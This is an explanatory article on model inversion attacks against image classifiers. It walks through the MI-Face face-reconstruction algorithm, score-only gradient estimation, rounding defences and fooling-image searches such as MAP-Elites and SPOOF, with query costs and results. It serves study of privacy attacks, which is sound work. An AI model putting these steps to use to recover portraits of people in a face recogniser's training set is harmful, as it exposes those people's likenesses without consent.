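# Model inversion attacks on image classifiers: recovering class representatives by optimisation, and why unconstrained search yields unrecognisable images

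## The search problem and what the attacker can see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or the employees of a company. Its developers train it by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until it labels a collection of example pictures correctly. A model inversion attack uses the trained classifier to learn something about those examples. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes this as running the model backward. The attacker starts from an output, such as a class name, and looks for an input that produces it.

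For most classes, such as cats, a picture of a typical member would be harmless. In a face recogniser, though, each class is one person, so a picture of the class is a portrait of that person. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) recovered recognisable faces from small classifiers and pointed out that many people may be able to query a face recogniser without having access to its training photographs. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that face classifiers, including some with purpose-built defences, leak at 1.16 to 6.59 times the rates that standard tests had suggested.

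### From pixels to confidence scores

A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). These numbers, written in one column, form a vector, x. The classifier is a function f that turns x into a list of confidence scores between 0 and 1, one per class.

The network computes its output in two steps. First, it computes a logit for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The Stanford CS231n lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025) work through an example with a four-pixel picture whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat logit is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. A deep network has many layers of computation between the pixels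 and the logits, but it also produces one logit per class.

The softmax formula converts the logits z_1, …, z_m into confidence scores. For class c the score is

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m)).

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Another example from the same slides has logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which gives scores of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

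Softmax scores are relative, so an attacker can raise the score of a class without making the picture look more like that class. Suppose the logit of 3.2 belongs to "cat". The attacker can make the picture more cat-like, which raises the cat logit, or leave the cat logit alone and push the rival logit from 5.1 down to 0, which lifts the cat score from 0.13 to 0.95. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) met this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when they generated pictures to visualise the classes of a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They maximised the raw logit of the class they wanted, and found that the class showed up less clearly when they maximised the softmax score instead.

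### Changing the image instead of the weights

Model inversion began with a problem small enough to solve by trying every answer. In earlier work, which the 2015 paper recounts, Fredrikson and other colleagues attacked a model that suggests a starting dose of the drug warfarin from a patient's history and genes. Their attacker knew everything about a patient except one genetic marker, ran the model with each possible value of that marker, and kept the most likely one. An attacker cannot try every possible image in the same way. The photographs in the 2015 face experiments had 10,304 pixels each, with 256 possible shades of grey per pixel, so the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

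The attacker therefore needs to know how to change the image, and can use a gradient to find out. A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each of a set of numbers changes slightly. During training, the developer holds the images fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the weights to find out how to adjust them. For inversion, Simonyan and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and used the gradient with respect to the image to adjust its pixels. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

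In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the cat logit with respect to the image is the list of cat weights. Brightening the fourth pixel by one unit adds 2.0 to the logit and brightening the second subtracts 0.5, so an attacker looking for a cat would brighten the fourth and darken the second. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

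### The objective

Written as an optimisation problem, the attack is to find the x that minimises

loss(f(x), c) + λ R(x).

Here c is the target class, whose appearance the attacker wants to recover. The loss measures how far the classifier is from confidently predicting c. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log p_c, where p_c is the classifier's score for c. It is 2.04 at a score of 0.13, 0.05 at 0.95, and 0 at 1. R(x) is small for images the attacker considers plausible and large for others, and λ sets the weight of plausibility relative to the score. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same objective, as do Wang and Luan.

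R expresses a prior, meaning whatever the attacker uses to prefer some images over others before running the classifier. Simonyan and colleagues used a very crude one, the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values. Total variation, another standard choice, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. An attacker can also build the prior into the search by considering only images that a generator (a network trained to produce realistic images) can make.

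Bayes' rule gives a reason for the two-part form. The attacker wants images that are likely given the class, and their probability P(x | c) is proportional to P(c | x) · P(x). Taking negative logarithms gives −log P(c | x) − log P(x), plus a constant that does not depend on x. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, if one accepts the classifier's confidence score as an estimate of P(c | x). The second is R with λ set to 1. P(x) is the probability of the image regardless of its class, which the classifier's confidence scores do not estimate.

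Leaving R out therefore assumes that every arrangement of pixels is equally likely beforehand, so television static is as likely as a portrait. Zhou and colleagues note that the problem is also ill-posed, because many different inputs can fit the desired output about equally well. If static and a portrait both score 0.99 for the target class, they have the same loss, so the objective does not favour the portrait. According to the survey, when the target is a deep network, a search over raw pixels with weak priors degenerates into images that score highly but are meaningless to people. An attacker who looks at such an image will see that the search has failed, but the loss is already close to zero and cannot guide the search towards a better image.

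Zhou and colleagues call these failed results adversarial samples. In the usual sense, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. NIST (2025) traces the term to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that would cause this. Given a real image x, they minimised the length of δ subject to the classifier labelling x + δ as class c. An attacker with the weights can solve this by following gradients with respect to the input, as in inversion. But an adversarial example has to stay close to a real image of another class, while an inversion search may start from a blank image and move anywhere R permits. Inversion also relies on the classifier being right, whereas an adversarial example is meant to be misclassified.

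### What counts as recovery

An inversion attacker hopes to find a class representative, an image that shows what members of the target class look like but need not copy any training image. For a face recogniser, this would be a picture from which an acquaintance could recognise the person, even if it is not a real photograph.

The literature is inconsistent about what model inversion aims to recover. NIST states that inversion yields images semantically similar to those in the training set and cannot directly reconstruct the training data, and it lists separately some newer attacks that do reconstruct individual training samples. Zhou and colleagues define the goal more ambitiously, as minimising the distance between the recovered images and the private training images, though they add that attacks usually recover representative examples or a subset. They also note that the attacker cannot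 compute this distance without the private images. Only researchers who hold the training set can measure it, after the attack is over. Under either definition, the attacker has to optimise a substitute for the stated goal.

Two other attacks on trained models are easy to confuse with inversion. In membership inference, as *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines it, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's outputs to build a copy of it or work out its parameters.

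### Access to the classifier

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute exact gradients in private, as often as needed. Developers give attackers this access whenever they publish a model for download. Some of the commercial services that Fredrikson and colleagues examined let model owners decide whether to allow white-box access.

With score-only access, which a typical online service provides if it reports its confidence, the attacker can submit images and read the scores but cannot see the parameters. The attacker therefore cannot compute exact gradients, but can still change an image slightly and check whether the target score went up. *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input as a key enabler of inversion attacks.

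An attacker with label-only access sees just the predicted class. Most small changes to an image don't change the label, so a query is informative mainly near the boundary between classes. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla and Chen (2022) recovered faces from labels alone, which Fredrikson and colleagues had said in 2015 "would seem impossible". Kahla and Chen argued that this setting is the more practical threat.

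The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are used inconsistently. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) reserves "black-box" for score-only access and puts label-only attacks in a separate category, while Wang and Luan call both "black-box". NIST, which has to cover every kind of attack on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system. This includes the training data, so such an attacker would have no reason to attempt an inversion.

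### What the attacker already knows

The attacker's choice of R depends on prior knowledge, while access determines which queries the attacker can make to the classifier. In the extreme case, the attacker has no prior knowledge beyond the number of inputs and outputs, and doesn't know that the inputs are pixels. Zhou and colleagues call this strict model inversion and treat it as a limiting case, since even the early attacks typically assumed some knowledge, if only the identity of the target.

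An attacker who knows that the inputs are images can improve the search a little by adding a total-variation penalty, which favours images with similar neighbouring pixels, as photographs tend to have. Knowing the classifier's purpose narrows the search much further. The input to a digit reader is a few strokes on a plain background, and the input to a face recogniser has two eyes above a mouth. Unless the class labels are only index numbers, the attacker can often guess the purpose from them. A list of personal names, for example, suggests a face recogniser.

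The best-informed attackers in this literature also have public data of the same kind as the private data. Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker targeting a face classifier can use faces gathered from the internet, without knowing who is in the training set. The attacker can train a generator on these faces and restrict the search to images that look like faces. The attack's success depends on how closely the public faces resemble the private ones.

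An attacker's access to a model and knowledge of what it classifies vary independently. Someone who downloads an undocumented network has every gradient but may not know what it classifies, while a customer of a face-recognition service may see only names but still be able to collect a million photographs of faces. The distinction also matters when judging results, because a search confined to realistic faces will return a realistic face whether or not it has extracted any information about the target from the classifier. Zhou and colleagues list reconstructions that are realistic but unrepresentative of the training data among the recurring failures of such attacks.

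## Faces recovered from a 40-person classifier

The best-known success of pixel-space search is the face experiment that Fredrikson and colleagues published in 2015. Their attacker knows a person's name and has a classifier that recognises that person, but has no photographs from the training set. The attack succeeds if the attacker can then pick the person out of a set of face photographs. The search usually succeeded on the simplest of the three classifiers they tried, even though the objective contained no prior.

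### The photographs and the three classifiers

The photographs came from the AT&T Laboratories Cambridge face database, which has ten black-and-white pictures of each of 40 people. Lighting and expression vary, and some people appear both with and without glasses. The researchers used seven pictures of each person for training (280 in total) and three for validation (120 in total). Each picture is 112 pixels high and 92 wide, or 10,304 pixel values.

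The researchers trained three networks on these pictures. The first, softmax regression, is a linear classifier that computes one logit per person and applies the softmax function to the logits. The second, a multilayer perceptron, has a hidden layer of 3,000 units between the pixels and the scores. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and the final layer performs softmax regression on those 3,000 values. The third has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, which the researchers trained as autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a list of numbers, usually shorter than the input, and then rebuilds the input from that list.

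The error rates on 120 validation pictures were 7.5% for softmax regression (nine mistakes), 4.2% for the perceptron (five) and 3.3% for the autoencoder network (four). The three classifiers differed by at most five mistakes, but the images that the attack recovered from them differed a great deal.

### The MI-Face algorithm

The researchers called their search MI-Face. It minimises

cost(x) = 1 − p_c(x) + AuxTerm(x),

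where p_c(x) is the confidence score of the target person. AuxTerm is a slot for anything else the attacker knows, and plays the part of the prior R(x) in the general objective. The researchers used it in a second attack, in which the attacker has a blurred photograph and wants to sharpen it enough to identify the person. For reconstruction from a name alone they set it to zero, so the cost is simply 1 minus the score. The algorithm then runs as follows.

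1. Start from x = 0, a completely black picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost at the current picture and subtract λ times that gradient. (Here λ is the step size, 0.1, and not the weight of a prior.)
3. Apply a clean-up function called Process. For softmax regression and the perceptron, this function leaves the picture unchanged.
4. Stop if the new cost is no lower than any of the costs from the last β = 100 steps.
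5. Stop if the new cost is at most γ = 0.99.
6. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a limit of α = 5,000 steps. At the end, return the picture with the lowest cost found.

Step 5 is almost certainly a misprint. It stops the search once the cost falls to 0.99, which means a confidence score of only 0.01. With 40 people, a picture that favours nobody already scores 1/40, or 2.5%, for each of them, so most searches would end after one step. The paper's prose reverses the comparison and stops the search when the cost is *at least* γ, but that rule would never stop a search whose score is rising. Step 5 does not fit the perceptron's average of 3,096 steps, and the rule in the prose does not fit softmax regression's average of 5.6. Presumably the researchers meant the search to stop when the confidence score reached 0.99.

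Later software leaves it unclear whether the 0.99 threshold applies to the cost or to the score. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox keeps the value, but its documentation, *Model Inversion MIFace*, describes it as a "threshold for descent stopping criterion", which could mean either. Another library, AIJack, has no threshold and runs for a fixed number of steps, 100 by default.

For the autoencoder network, the researchers searched over the 1,000 numbers that the first hidden layer produces, rather than over pixels. At every step, the Process function decoded those numbers into an image, removed noise, sharpened the result and encoded it again. This needs white-box access because the attacker has to separate the layers. It also introduces an implicit prior, since the decoder had learned to rebuild faces from the private photographs. Fredrikson and colleagues found that the clean-up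 removed a substantial amount of noise and made the features easier to recognise. Even so, the autoencoder network gave the blurriest images of the three models. The perceptron gave a faint outline of a face, while softmax regression generally gave sharp, recognisable features.

Softmax regression was also the quickest to invert, at 1.4 seconds per face. The perceptron took about 21 minutes and the autoencoder network about 11. The autoencoder searches averaged 4,728 steps out of a possible 5,000, so most must have reached the limit or come close.

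### Whether people recognised the faces

To test whether the images were recognisable, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw one reconstruction beside five photographs from the AT&T set, and either chose the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The target was among the five in 80% of the trials. In 10% of the trials, the researchers replaced the reconstruction with an ordinary photograph to measure how well people match faces in general. They ran the attack on all 40 people and repeated each batch of trials three times.

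The photographs of the target came from the validation set, so the classifier had never trained on them. Workers had to recognise the same person in a different photograph rather than spot a copied training picture, which is the right test for a class representative. But choosing among five faces is much easier than identifying a stranger, and a beard or glasses might sometimes have been enough to pick the right one.

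For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall. When the target was among the five photographs, they identified the right person in up to 87% of cases. Guessing among the six possible answers would succeed about 17% of the time. Workers did worse with the two deeper networks, but still at least twice as well as guessing. The paper's introduction gives the average for softmax regression as "above 80%", with no explanation of how this relates to the 75% in the results.

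The introduction also reports close to 95% accuracy among skilled workers, defined as those who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. This definition selects workers partly for success at the task itself, so the 95% is a poor guide to how an average person would do. The overall accuracy of 75% is the safer figure, and it is still strong evidence that the attack recovered likenesses from softmax regression.

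### Why softmax regression gives a face

The success on softmax regression follows from the mathematics of the classifier. Let w_k be the list of 10,304 weights for person k, and b_k that person's constant. The logit is z_k = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k · x is the weighted sum of the pixels. The logarithm of the target's score is

log p_c = z_c − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_40)),

and its gradient with respect to the picture is

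∇ log p_c = w_c − (p_1 w_1 + … + p_40 w_40).

The attacker therefore adds the target's weights and subtracts an average of everyone's weights, with each person counted in proportion to their current score. If the classifier still gives another person a high score, the attacker mostly subtracts that person's weights.

MI-Face uses p_c in its cost instead of log p_c, which multiplies the gradient by p_c. The direction is the same, but at a score of 2.5% the step is 40 times shorter. Zhang (2021) used cross-entropy (−log p_c) as the cost in *MIA*, an unofficial reimplementation on the same split of the AT&T photographs, and reported better results. The images were slightly noisy because Zhang left out the denoising.

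Each w_k has one weight per pixel, so anyone with the weights can arrange them in a 112 by 92 grid and view them as a picture. Johnson (2019), in *Lecture 3* of a University of Michigan course, describes a linear classifier this way, as having one "template" per category. MI-Face starts from an all-zero (black) image and adds a mixture of the 40 templates at each step, so the final image is also a mixture of templates. Although the image has 10,304 pixels, the search on this classifier can move in at most 39 independent directions, because the amounts of the templates it adds and subtracts at each step cancel out. It therefore cannot produce most pictures of static unless the templates themselves look like static.

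The templates look like faces because of how training builds them. Suppose the developer trains with the usual cross-entropy loss and shows the classifier one photograph x. The training step changes each person's weights by a multiple of that photograph:

- if x shows person k, w_k gains η(1 − p_k) x;
- if x shows someone else, w_k loses η p_k x.

Here η is the size of the training step. After many such steps, w_k is its initial value plus a weighted sum of the training photographs. Photographs of person k mostly have positive weights, and those of other people negative ones.

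The very first step shows what this produces. If all the weights and constants start at zero, every score is 1/40. Let the developer take one step using all 280 photographs together. The seven photographs of person k enter w_k with a factor of 39/40 and the other 273 with a factor of −1/40, which gives

w_k = 7η × (average photograph of person k − average of all 280 photographs).

Features shared by all 40 people, such as the rough position of the head, largely cancel, leaving the differences between this person's face and the average face. As training continues, photographs that the classifier already gets right count for less, because 1 − p_k is close to zero for them, and harder ones count for more. The template is then no longer a plain difference of averages, but it is still a weighted sum of faces.

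An attacker who follows the gradient on this classifier in effect displays its weights as an image. AIJack's tutorial *MI-FACE vs DPSGD* attacks a softmax regression of the same size. It shows the extracted image next to the average of the target's ten photographs, which it labels "original image". Given the derivation above, comparing the extracted image with the average is sensible, since it does not correspond to any single photograph.

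A hidden layer weakens the connection between a person and a template, because no single pattern has to represent one person. In the perceptron, the gradient with respect to the picture mixes 3,000 patterns, one for each hidden unit, in proportions that change with the picture. Training still adds multiples of photographs to every pattern, but each pattern also keeps traces of its starting values, which are usually random.

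*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) offers some evidence that these patterns look little like pictures. Its networks sorted images into two groups and were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR). The first layer had 1,000 units, and the weights of no more than three or four resembled a training image. Maximising or minimising the networks' output gave noisy or blurry class representatives. A different method, introduced in the same paper, recovered dozens of actual training images from these networks. The networks had therefore kept a good deal of information about individual images that the search for a high or low output did not recover.

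In 2020, *The Secret Revealer* treated the success on softmax regression as the exception. It described inversion as successful only on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing, even for simple architectures. This judgement is harsher than the results of the 2015 matching test, in which workers beat guessing on the deeper networks, but it agrees with the faint, blurry images those networks gave.

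### Estimating the gradient from scores alone

Fredrikson and colleagues also tried the attack without white-box access, using only the model's scores to estimate the gradient numerically. The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and records the score each time. The difference between the two scores, divided by the difference in brightness, approximates the slope for that pixel. The attacker repeats this for every pixel before each optimisation step.

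On softmax regression this worked well. The images looked identical to those from exact gradients, and a face took about a minute. For the deeper networks, the cost is prohibitive:

| | Perceptron | Autoencoder network |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per gradient (2 × 10,304) | 20,608 | 20,608 |
| Time per gradient at 70 milliseconds a query | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Average steps with exact gradients | 3,096 | 4,728 |
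| Total queries | 64 million | 97 million |
| Total time | 52 days | 79 days |

These totals match the 50 to 80 days per face given in the paper. They are projections, and the one for the autoencoder network is especially rough because it combines figures from two different searches. Its step count comes from the search over 1,000 hidden numbers, which an attacker without the weights could not carry out, but its time per step assumes a search over all 10,304 pixels. The number of steps a pixel search on that network would need is unknown.

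The difference between a minute and two months comes mainly from the number of steps. Queries to the softmax regression model must also have been much faster, because its 5.6 steps would have taken more than two hours at 70 milliseconds a query.

Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, count the 2015 attack as a failure under score-only access. They cite the 50 to 80 days and say the resulting images are meaningless and do not form recognisable faces. This judgement is reasonable for networks with hidden layers, but it overlooks softmax regression, for which the 2015 researchers got the same faces with or without the weights.

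### Rounding the scores

Numerical estimation relies on very small changes in the score, which suggested rounding as a simple defence. Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the softmax classifier's scores to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and repeated the score-only attack. The attack no longer produced a recognisable image when scores were rounded to 0.05, and it produced an empty picture when they were rounded to 0.1.

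If a slight change to one pixel moves the true score by much less than the rounding interval, both queries usually return the same number and the estimated slope is zero. The search is most vulnerable at the start, when a black picture scores roughly 0.025 for each of the 40 people. With a rounding interval of 0.1, the reported score stays at 0 until the true score reaches 0.05, and a slight change to one pixel will not raise it that far. Every estimated slope is therefore zero, and the search never leaves the black picture.

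The researchers concluded that a face recogniser could return rounded scores precise enough for many purposes and still resist reconstruction. But they had tested rounding only against their existing attack, and they acknowledged that an attacker might adapt. Their conclusion looks weaker now that the label-only attack by Kahla and Chen works without scores. Rounding also doesn't protect against an attacker who has the model's weights.

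### The objection that inversion returns an average

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues accepted that the 2015 attack produced recognisable faces but disputed what this implied about inversion in general. They argued that the attack constructs an average of the features that characterise a class. In a face recogniser, every training picture in a class shows the same person, so the average looks like that person. They stressed that this holds only for face recognition. If a class contains many different people or objects, the average does not resemble any of them.

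They tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The target was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Inversion gave ten images, none of which people could recognise. The best, for the truck class, vaguely resembled the average of all the truck pictures.

The derivation for softmax regression supports much of this. Its templates begin as differences between averages, and the average of hundreds of trucks seen from different angles is a blur. A recovered face is only roughly an average, because the search also subtracts what other classes look like. Still, the attack did not have to extract any particular photograph to produce a face.

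The CIFAR-10 test does not show that varied classes are the whole explanation, because its classes were more varied and its network was much deeper than in the successful 2015 attack. The 2015 experiments come closer to separating these two factors. All three classifiers used the same photographs of the same 40 people, but the recovered image still deteriorated from sharp features to a faint outline when the researchers added a hidden layer. One person per class was therefore not enough to guarantee a clear face. The autoencoder result is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the search method as well as the network.

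Shokri and colleagues also questioned whether inversion reveals anything specifically about the training data. In the earlier warfarin attack, inference of the genetic marker was only 4% more accurate for patients in the training set than for others, because the model had captured a correlation that holds for patients in general. This argument is weaker for faces. A face recogniser has a class for someone only because its developer supplied photographs of that person, so a recognisable portrait discloses something about the people in the training set, even if it matches none of their photographs.

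Despite these limits, some practical guides present the face result as the normal outcome of pixel-space search. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, a guide to the security company's testing software that was online in 2026, describes an attacker who starts from a blank image and nudges the pixels a few thousand times until the confidence approaches 1.0. The guide says this produces "a recognizable face" from the training set. It names MI-Face as the method but does not limit the claim to simple classifiers. Its sample run allows 5,000 queries for an input of 64 numbers, but on the AT&T photographs that would be about a quarter of the queries needed to estimate one gradient. In explaining how to read the results, Dreadnode acknowledges that a reconstruction can score high confidence "while looking nothing like a real member" of the class.

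## Unrecognisable images scored at 99.99 per cent

The best-known demonstration that searching a deep network can produce a high-scoring but meaningless image comes from computer vision research unrelated to privacy. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would confidently assign to each of its classes. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were what they called fooling images, which people cannot recognise but a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. Their main search used only confidence scores, so an attacker with access only to a face recogniser's scores could run it unchanged.

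The experiments used two convolutional networks. LeNet reads handwritten digits and mislabels 0.94% of the MNIST validation set. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, and its first guess is wrong for 42.6% of them.

### Searching by mutation

An evolutionary search makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, so it needs no gradient. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) presents as a way to find the best solution in each region of a search space instead of a single best solution overall. Here, it keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class.

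1. Fill the collection with random images.
2. Pick one stored image at random and mutate it, meaning alter it at random.
3. Submit the mutated image to the classifier and read its score for every class.
4. Wherever the score beats that of the current champion, make the mutated image the new champion of that class.
5. Return to step 2.

One query can replace the champions of several classes, which saves time for a researcher who wants images for all 1,000, but an inversion attacker usually wants only one class. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for a single class gave the same results, though they do not show the data.

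The search also needs few queries compared with other score-only attacks. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) rebuilt the experiment in *SPOOF* and put the longer of the two original ImageNet searches at about 8,000 queries per class. Estimating one gradient numerically, as Fredrikson and colleagues did for faces, would take 393,216 queries for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

### Free pixels and drawn patterns

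Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that it can mutate. The direct encoding stores every pixel separately, as 784 grey values for a digit or 196,608 colour values for an ImageNet picture. The images start as static. Each value starts with a 10% chance of mutating, which halves every 1,000 generations (rounds of mutation). A mutation therefore alters about 19,700 values of an ImageNet picture at first, but on average less than one after 15,000 generations.

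The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position, x and y, and outputs its colour. Running it once for each position draws the whole picture. Evolution changes the network's connections, weights and functions, so one mutation can affect the entire image. Passing x through a bell-shaped function makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing y through a sine wave makes the pattern repeat from top to bottom. The encoding is therefore a prior in favour of symmetry and repetition, though it contains no information about what objects look like.

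CPPNs could reasonably be expected to produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolve CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, and they have bred pictures of recognisable objects this way. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of these pictures to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had given the picture.

### What evolved

With free pixels, every run against LeNet took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that scored at least 99.99% for each digit, and they looked nothing like handwriting. With the CPPN encoding, images reached 99.99% after only a few generations. People still could not read these images as digits, although they had more strokes and some traces of the digits. Images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

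AlexNet was harder to fool when the search varied each pixel independently. After 20,000 generations, the median score across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although the search reached 99% or more for 45 classes. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. Many images scored at least 99.99% but were still unrecognisable.

For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran 50,000 real ImageNet photographs through the network. The correctly labelled ones had a median score of 86.7%, so a typical CPPN image scored about as high as a typical correctly labelled photograph. The best CPPN images scored much higher, and an inversion search with no prior would rank them above most real photographs of the class.

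The CPPN images contained some features of their classes. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the baseball had red stitching on white, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. People could often see why the network had assigned a label once they knew it, but would not have guessed it themselves. An inversion attacker knows the label, which helps if the class is "starfish" but much less if it is a stranger's name, because the attacker then does not know which features to look for.

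Many images also repeated the same element over and over. Removing some of the copies often lowered the score slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

The Picbreeder pictures suggest that the failure came from selecting images by score. CPPNs can draw recognisable objects, and people who select by eye find them, but Nguyen and colleagues selected by score and got regular patterns. Restricting the search to orderly images removed the static but left many high-scoring images that were orderly and meaningless.

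AlexNet's dog and cat classes were an exception, with low scores even for CPPN images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted these classes less because it was trained on many more images of dogs and cats than of other things. Alternatively, it may have been hard for the search to find an image that scored high for one breed without also scoring high for similar breeds, since softmax makes the classes compete. If the second explanation is right, a face recogniser might also be harder to fool, because all of its classes resemble one another, but they did not test this.

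### Exact gradients and other networks

Searching with exact gradients instead of evolution also produced mostly unrecognisable images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and followed the gradient of the softmax score until the score reached 99.99%. Adding penalties on the pixel values and blurring made the images clearer but slightly lowered their scores. Without those penalties, the method is much the same as MI-Face, which had produced likenesses on softmax regression.

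To test whether fooling images exploit only the quirks of one network, Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The two ImageNet networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the CPPN images, though both scored the image at 99% or more in only 6.1% of cases. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

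With 1,000 classes, even 17.3% is far above chance, so the unrecognisable patterns still carry some information that different networks use to identify the class. Many researchers judge inversion attacks with an evaluator, a separate classifier that checks whether a reconstruction shows the target class. An evaluator with the same design and training data as the target model could therefore approve a large share of images that no person would.

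Requiring several networks to agree only partly prevented unrecognisable images from scoring highly. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximise the average score from three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median score was 65.2%, and images for 231 of the 1,000 classes scored at least 90%.

### Teaching the network to reject them

An obvious remedy is to put the fooling images in a separate class and retrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CPPN images.

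Training MNIST networks to recognise fooling images as a separate class did not stop new images from fooling them. The researchers trained a new network with an eleventh class of 6,000 fooling images, evolved new images against it and added 1,000 of those to the class. They repeated the process, training a new network each time, until they had fifteen networks, including the original. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median score of newly evolved images was 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but above 97% for all the others, including 99.15% for the last.

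On ImageNet, one round of the same retraining, with 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, cut the median score of new CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not prevent fooling unless the extra class was about seven times as large as an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

A further test supports that explanation. When shown 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures, of a kind it had never seen, the retrained network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the drawing style, whether or not the picture showed anything. The low median is thus evidence of resistance to CPPN images. It does not suggest that inverting the retrained network would yield better pictures, and the test was not repeated with free pixels.

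### Newer networks

Image models have improved greatly since AlexNet appeared in 2012. To test whether newer designs are as easy to fool, Gupta and colleagues repeated both ImageNet searches in 2025 on three models: AlexNet; ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network; and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

They also added a much simpler search, which they named SPOOF. It starts with a black picture, picks one colour channel of one pixel at random, and tries a random value. If the target score rises, it keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. The search makes 50,000 such attempts per class. The median scores for the target class were:

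| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, free pixels | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Evolution, free pixels | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Evolution, CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Evolution, CPPN | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet column shows that free pixels had a low median in 2014 because the search stopped too early, not because AlexNet was robust to static. Settings like the original ones again gave a low median, but a larger and longer search raised it to 99.91%.

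The newest of the three designs, ViT-B/16, was generally the easiest to fool. SPOOF reached a median score of 95% on it after 13,700 queries. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool by evolution, but SPOOF reached 98.02% on it while changing only 1.25% of the picture. When Gupta and colleagues started SPOOF from random static instead of a black picture, ResNet-50 strongly resisted the attack. A network that looks robust against one search may therefore be vulnerable to another, or to the same search from a different starting point. Some classes were also harder to fool than the medians suggest, and SPOOF's mean score on AlexNet was only 75.42%.

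Gupta and colleagues also retrained all three networks with a fooling class, and concluded that this offers "no meaningful resilience". On ResNet-50, the median for evolution with free pixels fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, but SPOOF, with three times as many queries as before, still reached 99.72%. For CPPN images on AlexNet, the median fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, a much smaller drop than Nguyen and colleagues had seen. However, Nguyen and colleagues trained an entire new network for about ten days, whereas Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the final layer. Their conclusion holds for light retraining, but whether full retraining would protect a modern network is still an open question.

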